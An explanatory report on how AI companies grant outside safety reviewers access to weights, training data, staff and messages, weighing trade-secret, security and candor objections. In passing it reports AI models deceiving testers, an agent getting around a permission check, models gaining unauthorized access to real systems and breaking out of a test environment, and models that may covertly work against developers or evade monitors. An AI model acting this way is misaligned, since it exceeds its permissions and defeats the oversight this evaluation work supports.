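A company's files vary widely in how much they would help a rival and how much a reviewer needs them. The ratings below are rough judgments.

| Information | Value to a rival | Need for judging risk | Workable condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Very high; a copy replaces most of the cost of building the model | Moderate; reviewers need to run tests on them but not to own a copy | Weights stay on company machines, and reviewers run tests there |
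| Training methods | Very high | High for what training rewards or hides; low for tricks that only save money | Reviewers read them on site and publish conclusions without the recipe |
| Compute | High for future plans; lower for past totals | Moderate; higher when a company promises to slow down or to fund safety work | Reviewers check exact figures and publish shares or ranges |
| Research-speed data | Low for the overall rate; high for a breakdown by technique | High | The company publishes rates and uncertainties, and a government institute reads the breakdown |
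| Test results | Low to moderate | Very high | Reviewers publish them, except details that would help someone cause harm |
| Incident logs | Low | Very high | Reviewers publish a summary once the company has fixed the fault, without customers' names |

The information reviewers need most, such as test results and incident logs, is mostly of little value to rivals. A competitor gains little from learning that a model deceived its testers in 4% of trials, or that an agent got around a permission check in June. Such information can be embarrassing, but trade secret law isn't meant to protect a company from embarrassment.

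Companies' need for secrecy and reviewers' need for access conflict most over training methods and research-speed data. Reuters' source on past dealings with the companies said that what a company considers crucial intellectual property can overlap with what a reviewer needs to judge a model's risk, and that the overlap leads to arguments and redactions. To find out whether training taught a model to hide its mistakes, a reviewer has to know what the training rewarded. Tools that let outsiders check a claim without seeing the underlying data may eventually reduce this overlap, but they don't yet remove it.

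### A reason to limit publication, and seldom a reason to refuse access

On the first of the four checks, exposing training methods, compute plans or detailed data on research speed would do real and possibly very large harm, though no evaluator is known to have caused such harm. Publishing test results or incident logs would do little harm in most cases.

Conditions on access would prevent most leaks of trade secrets. A reviewer can sign a confidentiality agreement, read the most sensitive files on the company's machines, and stay off any team that is reviewing a competitor. A reviewer who changes jobs would still pose some risk. A company could reduce it by offering to pay reviewers who have seen its most valuable methods to wait six months before joining another developer. This would be expensive per person, but embedded teams are tiny compared with the companies' own research staff.

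AI companies already trust departing employees and some competitors with sensitive information, which weakens their case for refusing access to outside reviewers. Anthropic has rented much of its computing power from Amazon and Google, which both build models and must know a good deal about how much Anthropic uses. Microsoft, which also trains its own models, has held rights to much of OpenAI's technology for years. These partners are under contract and the companies need them, whereas no company needs an auditor to train a model. That explains why the companies accept the risk with partners and resist it with auditors, but it doesn't make auditors riskier. A six-person evaluation team with no models to sell poses less risk than a cloud provider with a rival product.

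Protecting trade secrets also justifies less than the companies have used it for. It justifies Anthropic's cuts to the details of algorithmic progress and bottlenecks, though perhaps not all of them. A company can also fairly refuse to hand over a copy of its weights, or to explain a cost-saving trick that has no bearing on risk. But trade secrecy doesn't justify Anthropic's dropping the compute check, the approval of whole reports, or a refusal to let a parliamentary committee read evidence in confidence.

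For everything else, a worry about trade secrets supports limits on what a reviewer may publish. But the company shouldn't be the only judge of what counts as a secret, because readers can't tell whether a cut protects a training method or the company's reputation. METR could tell them that important evidence was missing, and roughly what kind, but it had no power to contest a cut, and it acknowledged that it might lose future access if it criticized redactions. A government AI institute, or an arbitrator both sides had agreed on beforehand, could settle such disputes if it were allowed to read the full text and didn't depend on the company's goodwill. Anthropic could still protect its methods, but it would have to persuade the institute or arbitrator that each cut was necessary.

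## Would outside access spread dangerous information or weaken security?

Outside review raises two separate security worries, which AI companies and commentators often conflate. The first is that a published report on how well a model helps with pathogens or cyberattacks might teach an attacker something. The second is that every extra person or organization with access gives thieves another target. A reviewer who published nothing would remove the publication risk but could still have a laptop stolen.

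### What a capability report could teach an attacker

Some test material is dangerous. A biological test may include correct answers to laboratory questions that beginners usually can't answer, and the transcript of a successful cyber test records a working attack. In *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI*, Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert (2026) rate the risks of each kind of access for the Royal United Services Institute (RUSI), a British defense think tank. They rate evaluation data high for accidental exposure, because results can reveal a model's known weaknesses, but low for weaponization, meaning that it contributes little directly to real attacks.

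AI companies rarely cite this danger as a reason for turning a reviewer away. Anthropic has named misuse among its reasons for not publishing all safety-relevant information. But no major developer seems to have said publicly that it kept biological or cyber test results from a reviewer because they were too dangerous. In the best-known decision of this kind, Anthropic restricted access to a model rather than to test results. In April 2026 it limited Claude Mythos, which was unusually good at finding and exploiting software flaws, to selected organizations. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic is giving companies, including Amazon, Apple, and Microsoft, access*, reports that the aim was to help them prepare their defenses.

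Outsiders still published findings about Mythos that were of little use to attackers. The UK AI Security Institute judged it substantially more capable at cyber offense than any model the institute had tested before, according to The Next Web (2026). That finding gives banks a rough idea of how worried to be, but it doesn't explain how to attack them. Fortune (2026) reports that Mozilla, the maker of the Firefox browser, used Mythos to find and patch 271 vulnerabilities. Mozilla could safely announce that number because it had already fixed them.

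When reviewers find something dangerous, they can usually publish what they tested for, how the model compared with earlier models or human experts, and whether it crossed the company's danger threshold. They leave out the test questions, the model's answers and any technique that made the model more useful to an attacker. The developer gets the full version, and so does a government AI institute if the finding affects national security. Reviewers can release the details of a software flaw once its owner has fixed it, but biological details have to stay private because a pathogen can't be patched the way software can.

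When a reviewer publishes a conclusion without its evidence, readers can't check it, though a second reviewer with access to the private version could check it for them. Criminals can also learn from the conclusion which model is worth stealing. Reviewers add little to that risk when the developer has already advertised the model's ability, as Anthropic did with Mythos. OpenAI's Sam Altman called that promotion "fear-based marketing", according to Fortune.

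### Reviewers who are specialists

The worry about instructing attackers doesn't apply well to reviewers of biological and cyber risks, who are often specialists. A virologist must already know the standard laboratory methods to judge whether the model's answers are right. Sometimes the reviewer has the dangerous information. Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025), in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*, point out that test questions about national-security subjects can themselves be harmful, which gives reviewers a reason to hide them from the developer.

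Developers also depend on outsiders for this kind of testing. In July 2026 Anthropic searched its past cyber tests and found that Claude models had gained unauthorized access to the real systems of three organizations. The models were running without their cyber safeguards, and Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* attributes their internet access to a misconfiguration in a third party's evaluation environment. A company that already relies on outside specialists to test its models without safeguards can't easily argue that letting specialists read the results is too dangerous.

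The argument would be stronger if a model produced an idea that was new to virology, because a virologist reviewing the transcript would be one of the few people able to act on it. That is a good reason to vet reviewers and let very few people see such a transcript, but it applies equally to the company's own biologists. Generalist reviewers seldom need the full transcript. An auditor checking whether staff followed the release procedure can read a version without the laboratory steps.

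The July incidents also showed that tests of dangerous abilities can do damage. On August 4 the UK institute reported that Claude Mythos 5 had taken unauthorized actions on the live internet during a test in which the institute had deliberately given it internet access. But in-house testing isn't clearly safer, since OpenAI's models broke out of an isolated test environment before they attacked Hugging Face. Good containment seems to matter more than who runs the test.

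### What attackers reached at METR

METR's two security incidents of 2026 are the best public evidence about whether outside reviewers are a security weak point. In its account of the incidents, METR (2026) sorts the data it gets from AI companies into four categories, from least to most sensitive. The first is already public, and the second covers unpublished results from public models. The third includes output from private models, hidden chains of thought, and keys to models without safeguards. The fourth includes training processes, release dates and companies' internal incidents.

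In March a METR researcher was running AI agents on a personal cloud server, through an app that AI had largely written. A fault in the app left the server open to the internet for several days, and an attacker stole a key to METR's account for public models. Over three weeks the attacker used about $600,000 worth of credits, which the developer had given METR for free. METR was slow to notice, partly because its own tests are so large that heavy use and odd errors looked normal. It also had no bill or spending limit that could have alerted it. The researcher had no access to the two most sensitive categories, so the attacker didn't gain access to them either.

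The May incident was more worrying. Attackers who seemed to want money, and perhaps access to frontier models, probed METR's public systems. During the same period, a bug in METR's public transcript viewer made it possible to reach a database of unpublished results, where METR had accidentally put some output from sensitive models. METR took the faulty component offline during the attack and restored it a few days later without noticing the bug. An independent security researcher then found and reported the bug, and METR paid a reward. The attackers had tried the component in passing, but METR found no sign that they had discovered the bug or read anything non-public.

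METR doesn't appear to have lost any company's secrets, and neither incident exposed a model's weights. But a leading evaluator made two ordinary mistakes in one spring, and an attacker with better luck could have obtained sensitive output through the second. METR has since hired a security lead, separated its public systems from its internal ones and increased its monitoring. AI companies can reasonably ask reviewers to take such measures before sharing anything sensitive with them, and Hurel and colleagues recommend assessing each evaluator's security before access begins.

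### Break-ins through suppliers and contractors

In October 2026 the cybersecurity startup Cathedral told Anthropic that Cathedral's AI agents had entered some of Anthropic's internal systems. *Former DOGE Staffers' New Startup Claims It Hacked Anthropic* (Yildirim, 2026) reports that the agents took less than 12 hours to find ways in through flaws in business software made by other companies. They reached meeting transcripts, salaries, job offers and Slack messages. Anthropic confirmed that Cathedral had entered a limited part of its sales, human resources and IT systems, but said the researchers had not reached model weights, source code or users' conversations. It also said they had earlier spent several days trying and failing to break into Anthropic's own software.

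A Chinese report, 凤凰网's *前DOGE成员创办的AI初创公司Cathedral称12小时内攻破Anthropic内部系统* (2026), adds that Anthropic's monitoring flagged some of the activity before Cathedral came forward, and that Anthropic cut off access the same day. Alex Stamos, a security executive who reviewed Cathedral's draft for the *Washington Post*, thought the problem was significant and that Anthropic could have managed its suppliers better. The two companies disagree about how serious the intrusion was, and neither is neutral. Cathedral sells security tools, and one of its founders was reportedly involved in the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic, while Anthropic had an interest in making the intrusion sound minor.

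Cathedral gained access through a weakness in software that Anthropic used for sales and administration, and no reviewer played any part. Cathedral was also working under Anthropic's bug-bounty program, which pays outsiders to look for vulnerabilities, although Anthropic says Cathedral broke the program's rules. Outsiders who look for weaknesses can improve a company's security as well as threaten it, and METR's transcript bug was discovered in much the same way.

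Two other cases support the companies' fears more directly. Tom's Hardware reports that a worker at one of Anthropic's contractors used that position to get into Mythos while access was still restricted. In 2023, Meta gave its LLaMA model to approved outside researchers, and Hurel and colleagues recount that the full weights then appeared on a file-sharing network. Outsiders with legitimate access can clearly enable a security breach. But the LLaMA leak was so damaging because Meta had distributed copies of the model, and a reviewer can test a model without receiving a copy.

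### Six more people or one more organization

A few outside reviewers might add little to the risk of theft if they work under the same conditions as staff. Suppose, using invented numbers, that 600 of a developer's staff have sensitive access, and that each year a thief has a 1 in 10,000 chance of getting in through any one of them. The chance of at least one theft in a year is then about 5.8%. Adding six reviewers under the same conditions raises it to about 5.9%.

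If the reviewers also keep sensitive notes and model output on their own organization's systems, and thieves have a 2% chance per year of breaking into those systems, the total risk rises to about 7.8%. Those systems add roughly thirty times as much risk as the six people do.

Nobody knows the real probabilities of theft, but a theft from the reviewer's office would do less harm than one from the developer's, because there is much less there to steal. But reviewers may see more than a typical engineer does. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2026) warns about showing third parties even high-level information on security architecture, since anyone who inspects a company's defenses learns how they are laid out. Still, the information reviewers take away with them probably matters more than the number of reviewers.

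### Working on the company's machines

The simplest remedy is for reviewers to take home as little as possible. They work in the developer's office, on a computer that can open the relevant files and models but can't send them anywhere, and the system logs what they open. They write their report on the same machine, and both sides check the draft for dangerous details before it leaves the building. The reviewers' accounts then expire automatically.

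Tlaie and Farrell (2025), in *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, prefer on-site work for this reason, but they considered it unfeasible at the time. They worried mainly that governments would treat foreign inspectors as spies, and there was no international body to send inspectors instead. Voluntary reviews have avoided that problem. METR worked inside Anthropic for eleven weeks in the autumn, and noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident* reports that METR spent six days on site at OpenAI for its August investigation.

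Reviewers who work on-site can still remember what they read, and the developer can watch their tests. Bucknall and colleagues call this a mutual privacy problem, in which each side needs information that the other wants to keep secret. The reviewer needs to know how the model was built, which the developer wants to protect. The developer wants assurance that the reviewer is following the rules, but the easiest way to get it is to watch the tests, which reveals the questions. If those questions end up in the training data, a good score no longer means much. Bucknall and colleagues compare this with Volkswagen's emissions scandal, in which software in the cars recognized the official test and changed how the engine behaved.

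Remote testing through the developer's own interface has the same weakness, because the developer could record every question. Some developers promise some customers not to keep their data, but Bucknall and colleagues found it unclear whether evaluators get this promise or could verify it. Supervising evaluators more closely may protect the company but make the results less trustworthy.

### Matching access to the task

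Tiered access gives a reviewer only what a particular question requires. Hurel and colleagues, whose work Google funded, consulted 39 experts and rated different types of access against risks such as model theft and stolen passwords. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because an intruder could remove safeguards or plant hidden behavior. Asking the model questions and reading its evaluation results carried the least risk overall.

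A reviewer checking whether a model helps with cyberattacks may only need to prompt a version without safety filters, while one looking for hidden goals may need to examine the model's internal activity. If a reviewer needs to fine-tune a model, the developer can supply a separate copy on an isolated machine so that the changes don't reach the public product.

Tiers reduce the damage from a mistake, but no level is completely safe. Rivals can imitate a model by collecting enough of its answers, and a stolen password is a problem at every level. The ratings are expert judgments rather than measured rates of harm, and Hurel and colleagues found no shared international standard for granting access. They still reject "a blanket restriction" and favor protections suited to each evaluation.

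### Secure computing environments

A secure enclave, also called a trusted execution environment, is a sealed part of a computer whose contents even the machine's operator can't read. Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, used one to run safety tests so that the developer never saw the questions and the auditor never saw the weights. Their method works as follows:

1. The hardware starts the enclave and signs a statement of exactly what software is running inside.
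2. The developer and the auditor check the statement, then send in the model and the test in encrypted form.
3. The enclave runs the test and releases only the overall result, with a signed record that ties it to that model and that test.
4. Users of the model can later check that the version answering them is the one that earned the result.

This addresses the mutual privacy problem, but the prototype was slow and small. It ran a compressed version of Llama 3.1 with 8 billion parameters, far smaller than frontier models. The enclave produced 1.84 tokens (word fragments) per second, against 202 on an ordinary graphics processor, and cost $5.80 per 100,000 tokens instead of $0.12. Schnabl and colleagues expected suitable graphics processors to cut the extra cost to perhaps five times the normal price. At the time, however, this protection did not work across several processors at once, and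 the largest models need more than one.

Everyone involved also has to trust the hardware's manufacturer, and a single compromised enclave could leak both the model and the test. The method suits fixed tests with a numerical score, but it doesn't let a reviewer follow up on a strange answer or ask an engineer about a particular incident.

### Proving a fact without revealing the weights

Cryptography may eventually let reviewers check some claims without trusting special hardware. A zero-knowledge proof shows that a statement is true without revealing the information behind it. The developer publishes a commitment, a short code tied to the model's exact weights that doesn't disclose them. When the model answers a test question, the developer produces a proof that the answer came from those weights, and the reviewer checks it against the commitment. A developer then couldn't pass the test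 with a safer model and release a different one, because the proofs for the two wouldn't match the same commitment.

These proofs used to be impractically slow, but they got much faster in 2026. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that an earlier system, zkLLM, needed 388 seconds to prove one run of a 7-billion-parameter model. The paper's own method takes milliseconds, but it discloses some of the weights. By November, *Sable* (2026), using a 32-billion-parameter model, had cut the proving time per parameter and token to between a fortieth and a sixty-fourth of zkLLM's, partly because of better hardware. At that rate, a thousand tokens would take roughly 15 to 25 seconds. A long test of an AI agent might involve a million tokens, which would take at least four hours on the same hardware.

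Sable doesn't yet hide the weights. A system called FlashProve does, with similar overhead per active parameter and on a much larger model, though its published figure is for fairly short texts of 1,024 tokens. Other work aims to prove facts about training. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports tests on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Committing to the weights alone took about two minutes per billion parameters. If such methods reach frontier scale, a developer might be able to prove that it followed a stated training process without revealing the details.

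Speed is therefore becoming less of an obstacle, but a proof covers only the calculation it describes. It can't show that the test was good, that the company isn't running a more dangerous model elsewhere, or that managers listened to a warning. The auditing proposals that Bucknall and colleagues examined in 2025 also assumed that the developer could see the whole test, so they protected the developer's secrets but not the auditor's.

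Bucknall and colleagues suggest a less technical alternative, in which a neutral intermediary sees everything and tells each side only what it needs to know. A government AI institute might fill this role, since Brundage and colleagues note that the American and British institutes have already had deeper access than most private evaluators. Developers would have to give up some control over the evaluation, which may be harder to arrange than the cryptography.

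### What the security reasons justify

Theft through outsiders is much better documented than the spread of dangerous information. Meta's weights were stolen this way, and a contractor's worker got into Mythos. There is no well-known case of an attacker using a published evaluation to learn how to cause serious harm, partly because evaluators already leave out the dangerous details. The lack of cases therefore doesn't show that they could safely publish everything.

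Restrictions on access would prevent most of both harms. If reviewers read sensitive files only on the developer's machines, a break-in at the reviewers' office would expose little. If they publish their conclusions without test questions or transcripts, attackers would learn little from the report. A corrupt or careless reviewer would still be a risk, as a corrupt or careless employee already is. Yildirim, for example, mentions a former OpenAI engineer accused of planting a recording device in a restricted conference room.

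A flat refusal is hard to defend on security grounds, given the access companies already allow. They let contractors supply test environments for models with the safeguards off, and Anthropic shared Mythos with outside companies while it considered the model too dangerous for general release. As with trade secrets, a developer could reply that it needs its contractors more than its reviewers. It would then be arguing that independent review isn't worth a small additional risk, and it should have to say so openly.

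Security justifies refusing to send out a copy of the weights, to let a reviewer alter a live system, or to store sensitive output on computers that nobody has assessed. It also justifies keeping laboratory steps and working attacks out of public reports, and hiding them from reviewers who don't need them. It doesn't justify refusing a vetted specialist who is willing to read the results in the developer's office. It also doesn't justify withholding most records of who approved a release and why, as in the Northgate example.

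## Why do companies limit access to staff and internal discussions?

Staff at an AI company settle many questions in chat channels and meetings, and write up the answer later, if at all. Outside reviewers therefore ask to read messages and meeting records, and to interview employees without a manager in the room. OpenAI, for example, has been more willing to show reviewers its unreleased models than its staff's messages. A company can object that the messages contain confidential material, that employees might speak less freely if outsiders could read what they write, and that one engineer's passing remark could be reported as the company's position.

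### What messages and interviews add to the documents

Messages carry dates and names, so a reviewer can tell when a company learned of a problem and who knew. Suppose a risk report published in August mentions that a monitoring system had been missing some of the company's agents. The messages might show that staff noticed in July and fixed it in a day, or that they noticed in March and nobody found time to fix it. The report could read the same either way. Messages also record rejected arguments. A reviewer who reads only the finished safety case won't learn, for example, that two engineers thought the main test was too easy.

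A reviewer who finds an alarming internal message needs to ask its author what it meant. In November 2016, for example, a senior Boeing pilot told a colleague in a chat that new flight-control software on the 737 MAX was running wild in the simulator, and that he had unknowingly lied to regulators. The US aviation regulator didn't see the messages until October 2019, after two crashes involving that software had killed 346 people. Prosecutors charged the pilot with fraud, but his lawyers argued that he had been complaining about a faulty simulator, and a jury acquitted him in 2022.

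Figures can be just as ambiguous. METR wrote that much of the evidence Anthropic redacted from its October assessment had several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organizations were very unsure how to read it. Interviews with Anthropic's staff were therefore an important part of METR's work.

Reviewers who see only documents depend on what the company chose to write down. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) wrote *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* for METR using only the internal version of the August report. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right to call the risk low, mainly because its models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic harm. But they thought the report fell far short of ruling out misalignment (a model pursuing aims its developer didn't intend). Examples missing from the public version also made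 them think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than outsiders would suppose. The internal version was clearly useful, but Anthropic had still selected the examples in it.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) describes principles that OpenAI published in September. Among other things, the company wants assessors to check whether a team followed the conditions in a safety case. Documents alone seem insufficient for this, because a team that ignored a condition is unlikely to have written that down. Assessors would also have to look at logs and talk to staff.

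### What OpenAI's directors say they didn't know

People with authority over a company can still be badly informed about it. On November 17, 2023, the board of the nonprofit that controlled OpenAI dismissed Sam Altman, saying that he had not been "consistently candid in his communications with the board". Nearly all the staff threatened to leave, and he was back within five days.

Helen Toner, one of the directors who removed Altman, gave details on the podcast *The TED AI Show* in May 2024. She said the board learned of ChatGPT's launch from Twitter, and that Altman hadn't told the directors he owned the OpenAI Startup Fund. She also said he had several times given them inaccurate information about the company's few formal safety processes, which made it nearly impossible for them to know how well those processes worked.

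Altman said he disagreed significantly with her recollection, and OpenAI had already described his ownership of the fund as a temporary arrangement to get it started quickly. Bret Taylor, by then the board's chair, pointed to a review in which the law firm WilmerHale had concluded that Altman's dismissal did not arise from concerns about product safety or security, the pace of development or the company's finances. In its March 2024 summary of the review, OpenAI attributed the dismissal to a breakdown in trust and said that Altman's conduct did not require his removal.

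WilmerHale's conclusion is about why the directors acted, so it doesn't settle what they knew. They could have dismissed Altman for reasons unrelated to safety and still have learned of a major product from social media. OpenAI published only a summary, so outsiders can't check what WilmerHale found about Toner's specific complaints.

Some of the directors' information reached them unofficially. Ilya Sutskever, then OpenAI's chief scientist and a director, sent the independent directors a 52-page memo about Altman, according to his 2025 testimony in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. Most of its screenshots came from Mira Murati, the chief technology officer. Sutskever testified that he sent the memo as a disappearing email because he feared what Altman would do if he found out. He conceded that he hadn't checked some of Murati's claims with the other people involved. Someone with regular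 access to staff and messages could have checked them before the board had to act. The directors could dismiss the chief executive, which no outside evaluator has ever been able to do, but they lacked an ordinary way to find out what was happening in the company.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI granted in autumn 2026

Anthropic began carrying out its September pledge first. 春夏冬 (2026), in *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず*, reports that Anthropic gave six METR staff company hardware, a place to work, and nearly the same access to internal tools and systems as its own risk-assessment team. Anthropic can't veto the publication of METR's risk analysis, though EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that it can require redactions of certain sensitive findings. Anthropic could have blocked publication altogether under the older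 terms that governed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues, but it didn't, and it made no redactions.

Anthropic's staff use Slack, a workplace messaging program, so access close to the risk assessors' own should include many of the channels where they discuss their work. This is an inference from a promise about "tools and systems", and METR will have to report how much of the internal discussion its team could read. Even full employees can't normally read colleagues' private messages. Anthropic says it wants to close the gap between evaluators' understanding of a company's systems and the company's own, which would be hard if the evaluators never saw staff discussing those systems.

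In November, OpenAI divided the work among four groups, each with its own subject. In its announcement, which Mowshowitz quotes, OpenAI offers assessors some of the resources its own researchers use, depending on what each evaluation requires. These include source code, training data, monitoring systems and discussions with the engineers responsible.

| Reviewer | People and time | Subject | Main limit |
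|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Six people, from October | The company's risk assessments | Some redactions |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Six people, four months | Whether models covertly work against their developers | Approved list of employees; facts from conversations need confirmation |
| METR at OpenAI | Two assessments, the second agreed only provisionally | Misbehavior during training, then the quality of monitoring | One training run in the first phase |
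| Transluce at OpenAI | Six weeks, from early December | The quality of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected tests; no published results on internal-only models |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Embedded interpretability researchers | What happens inside models during training | Findings mainly for OpenAI's own researchers |

The scopes are narrow, but the work within them could still be thorough. METR will study OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training in which a model practices tasks and is rewarded for success) and set its own priorities within that run. It can test checkpoints and read records of misbehavior that the company's monitors caught. Goodfire's role is harder to count as oversight. Mowshowitz thinks it looks much like contract work for OpenAI, since the main readers will be the company's own researchers.

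Transluce states that its access is not comparable to an employee's. It can ask for more, but OpenAI decides whether to grant it, and Transluce will publish its requests and which ones OpenAI declined. OpenAI also approves which Transluce staff may take part, and can screen them for security problems and conflicts of interest. Transluce can take disagreements to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will also receive the complete, unredacted findings. This is an improvement on 2023, because some directors will now get information that managers haven't filtered.

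The restrictions on talking to staff are tighter. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety research group Nightingale, told NPR that only two of the four groups seem to be allowed to talk to employees, and that none has access to OpenAI's internal Slack. Apollo may speak to employees on an approved list. If someone not on the list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people not on the list, and that the industry has no standards yet for embedded evaluation.

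An assessor who wants a particular engineer's opinion can probably get it under these rules, perhaps after a few days. But if an engineer is worried about a manager's decision, the rules would identify that engineer to OpenAI before Apollo had heard what the problem was, so anyone afraid of retaliation would be unlikely to contact Apollo.

### Apollo's complaint about its scope

Within three weeks of the announcement, Apollo and OpenAI were arguing in public. *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, complained on social media that OpenAI understood the whole assessment to cover only "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's chief research officer, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access we were intending on giving Apollo" and said the company was disappointed at an attempt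 to influence decisions while the two sides were still talking.

Apollo had planned to assess four claims: that training did not encourage models to subvert human control, that tough tests do not bring out such behavior, that models have not attempted it while in use inside OpenAI, and that monitors could detect the reasoning behind it. With access to one part of one model's training, Apollo might be able to say something about the first claim, but it would learn almost nothing about what models did during internal use. In a memo that Faisal quotes, Nightingale similarly called the access insufficient for the claims Apollo was supposed to assess and less than OpenAI had promised in its announcement.

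Chen used the word "initial", so OpenAI may intend to widen the access later. Its announcement also promised only "selected" models and data for the first stage. But the announcement listed released and unreleased models, several kinds of records, and monitoring systems, which is hard to reconcile with an offer limited to one part of one model's training. If Meinke described OpenAI's position accurately, the company had narrowed its offer. If he didn't, OpenAI could settle most of the argument by publishing the scope it intended.

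Both sides had motives. Apollo wants more access and was negotiating for it, so Chen may well be right that Meinke hoped to put pressure on OpenAI. Apollo also knew beforehand that the terms were limited. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had earlier said they fell below its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo could complain publicly because it had insisted on the right to explain its working conditions, which Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes as an essential part of the agreement. In the remarks that Faisal quotes, Chen disputed Meinke's description but gave no reason for keeping the access narrow, so the four checks can't be applied.

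### Private material and company statements

The confidentiality argument is stronger for messages than for most other records, because staff don't sort their conversations by sensitivity. One Slack channel may contain a bug report, a customer's name, a release date and a remark about a colleague's sick leave. A reviewer looking for the bug report will probably read the rest, and the employees who wrote those messages never agreed to let a reviewer read them. The company could also lose legal privilege over messages to and from its lawyers if it shares them.

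Conditions on access would address much of this. A company can exclude its personnel and legal channels and let the reviewer search the rest on a company computer that logs each search. The reviewer could start more cautiously by requesting every message about a particular incident between two dates. An employee from outside the team under review could remove private material from the results and list what was removed. This takes staff time, and a dishonest company could use the removals to hide other material, but the reviewer would at least know that something was missing.

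Some outsiders already see AI companies' internal discussions. Financial auditors routinely read a company's board minutes, and Musk's lawsuit has put years of OpenAI's internal emails and messages into court records. A company could fairly reply that the lawsuit left OpenAI no choice. But even if audits are also compulsory, they suggest that an outsider can read the minutes in confidence without doing great harm.

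OpenAI requires Apollo to confirm employees' statements with the company unless Apollo finds independent evidence for them. This rule addresses a separate worry, that journalists and opposing lawyers may treat an employee's mistaken or outdated remark as an admission by the company once a respected evaluator publishes it. OpenAI has a legitimate interest in preventing that.

But Apollo could prevent it by stating what kind of evidence it has. It could write that three of the eight engineers interviewed thought the monitoring was inadequate, that it had found no records either way, and that OpenAI disagreed. Readers could then judge for themselves. Requiring confirmation goes further, since it lets OpenAI keep a true statement out of the report when no document supports it, and reviewers conduct interviews partly to learn things that nobody wrote down. The approved list makes this worse, because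 OpenAI also influences who speaks to Apollo. Apollo can report that OpenAI declined to confirm something, which is a useful protection but much less informative than the fact itself.

### Three dismissals at OpenAI

Employees also need to know what they may tell a reviewer. On October 1, the *Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had dismissed three members of its safety staff, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang. According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), the newspaper said they were dismissed for allegedly sharing confidential information with an outside AI safety organization. *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over 'abrupt' firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026) reports that Korbak and Balesni had worked on OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face incident, and that Korbak was METR's technical contact for its independent inquiry.

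In an open letter on October 8, the three denied wrongdoing and denied leaking concerns about the monitoring of OpenAI's Astra model to *The Information*, a technology news site. Korbak said OpenAI told him verbally, but not in writing, that it had dismissed him for how he communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Wang said the company accused her of opening an executive's email. She said it had given her that access for recruiting, and that IT had not acted on her request to remove it.

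OpenAI replied the next day. In a statement quoted in CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"*, it said a thorough investigation had found violations of clear policies on handling sensitive information. Bot Mutiny adds that the company denied dismissing the three researchers for raising safety concerns. OpenAI told Forlini that it had found a pattern of misconduct, and it didn't link the dismissals to METR or to the Hugging Face incident. But it did not disclose exactly what the three had done, so outsiders can't tell whether it punished a serious leak or an ordinary conversation with a reviewer.

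According to the letter, communications about the dismissals had left former colleagues "afraid to speak". This is plausible, although the people who wrote it are hardly neutral and there is no public survey of OpenAI's staff to test the claim. If a company's main contact with an outside investigator loses his job and his colleagues don't know exactly why, they will avoid anything that might have been the reason. This could happen even if OpenAI had excellent grounds for dismissing him.

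OpenAI has a policy against retaliation for raising concerns, set up an anonymous hotline in 2024, and explicitly acknowledges that employees may report to government agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission. That acknowledgment doesn't cover employees who talk to METR, which is not a government agency. OpenAI could address this by giving staff a written list of what they may discuss with embedded assessors and whom to ask when they aren't sure. This wouldn't require disclosing anything about the three dismissals.

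The letter also warned that OpenAI might use the dismissals to justify ending its work with METR or giving outside auditors much less access. OpenAI instead signed a new agreement with METR the following month. The agreements were narrower than Altman had promised in September, which fits the second warning, but no public evidence shows that the dismissals were the cause.

### Would staff speak less freely?

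Protecting candor may be the best general reason for keeping outsiders away from internal discussions, though AI companies haven't emphasized it in public. People who expect a stranger to read their messages might stop raising half-formed worries, or raise them only on the phone. The reviewer would then find little in the written record, and the company's own managers would be worse informed too. Governments use the same argument to withhold officials' advice to ministers and presidents.

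Some of the best evidence comes from the US Federal Reserve. Its interest-rate committee had long taped its meetings to help staff write the minutes, and most members believed the staff then erased the tapes. In October 1993 they learned that transcripts had survived, and the committee soon began publishing them with a five-year delay. This let researchers compare how members talked before and after they knew the public would read their words.

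Ellen Meade and David Stasavage found, in *Publicity of Debate and the Incentive to Dissent* (2008), that members became less inclined to voice disagreement over interest rates. In *Transparency and Deliberation within the FOMC* (2018), Stephen Hansen, Michael McMahon and Andrea Prat used software to sort the discussions by topic. They also found more conformity, but newer members seemed to prepare better, and by the researchers' measure of influence, this benefit appeared to outweigh the loss. The candor argument therefore has some support, but the committee's discussions didn't necessarily get worse overall.

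Staff at technology companies have also changed how they communicate when they expected hostile readers. In 2008 Google, facing lawsuits and investigations, told employees to think twice before writing about contentious subjects, and it set its chat program to delete messages after a day by default. In 2023 a federal judge found that Google had failed to keep chats it should have preserved for a lawsuit by Epic Games. An AI company that handled its safety discussions this way would be harder for anyone to oversee, including its own directors.

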